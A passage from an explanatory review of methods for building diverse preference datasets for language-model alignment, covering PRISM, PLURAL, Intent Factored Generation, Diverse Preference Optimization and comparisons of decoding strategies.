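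Other researchers have begun to use the dataset. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates separate preferences for 2,387 of its annotators along 15 dimensions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares it with two older datasets, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, to study how often models agree with users' claims. It finds that the datasets also differ in the kinds of users, claims and conversations they contain, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how the answers were generated. No independent group seems to have repeated the training comparison on PRISM prompts.

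*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) deals with validity more directly by starting from people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. A model turns these answers into realistic prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. Because the values come from real respondents, a position can enter the data even if the model is unlikely to produce it by default. However, the survey's questions limit what the dataset can cover, and the scenarios and wording are still synthetic.

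### Other ways to build the sets

Some methods sample content and wording separately. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), a model samples a short statement of intent, then writes the answer. In the voting example, a high temperature could vary the intent between "defend civic duty" and "oppose on grounds of liberty", while a low temperature for the answer kept the text readable. For DPO data, using a higher temperature for the intent gave better answers than a single temperature did at the same level of diversity, with rewards more than 25% higher at some levels. But the study measured diversity in this test with Self-BLEU, so the result doesn't show that the answers took more positions.

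*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which sampled answers become training examples. It takes the answers whose reward is close to the highest and picks the most unusual as the preferred one, then pairs it with the least unusual of the low-scoring answers. If sampling produces a well-written liberty answer, the method could therefore choose it over a slightly higher-scoring duty answer. Whether the method favours new positions or new words depends on how it defines "unusual", and one of its three definitions uses word frequency.

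No published preference dataset seems to compare nucleus sampling or diverse beam search with other ways of generating opinions for people to choose between. The nearest test is in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), which generated training questions for question-answering systems using ordinary beam search, diverse beam search at six penalty strengths and nucleus sampling at three thresholds. The trained systems performed almost equally well. Nucleus sampling at 0.75 did slightly better than the rest, but the researchers chose ordinary beam search because it was about twice as efficient.
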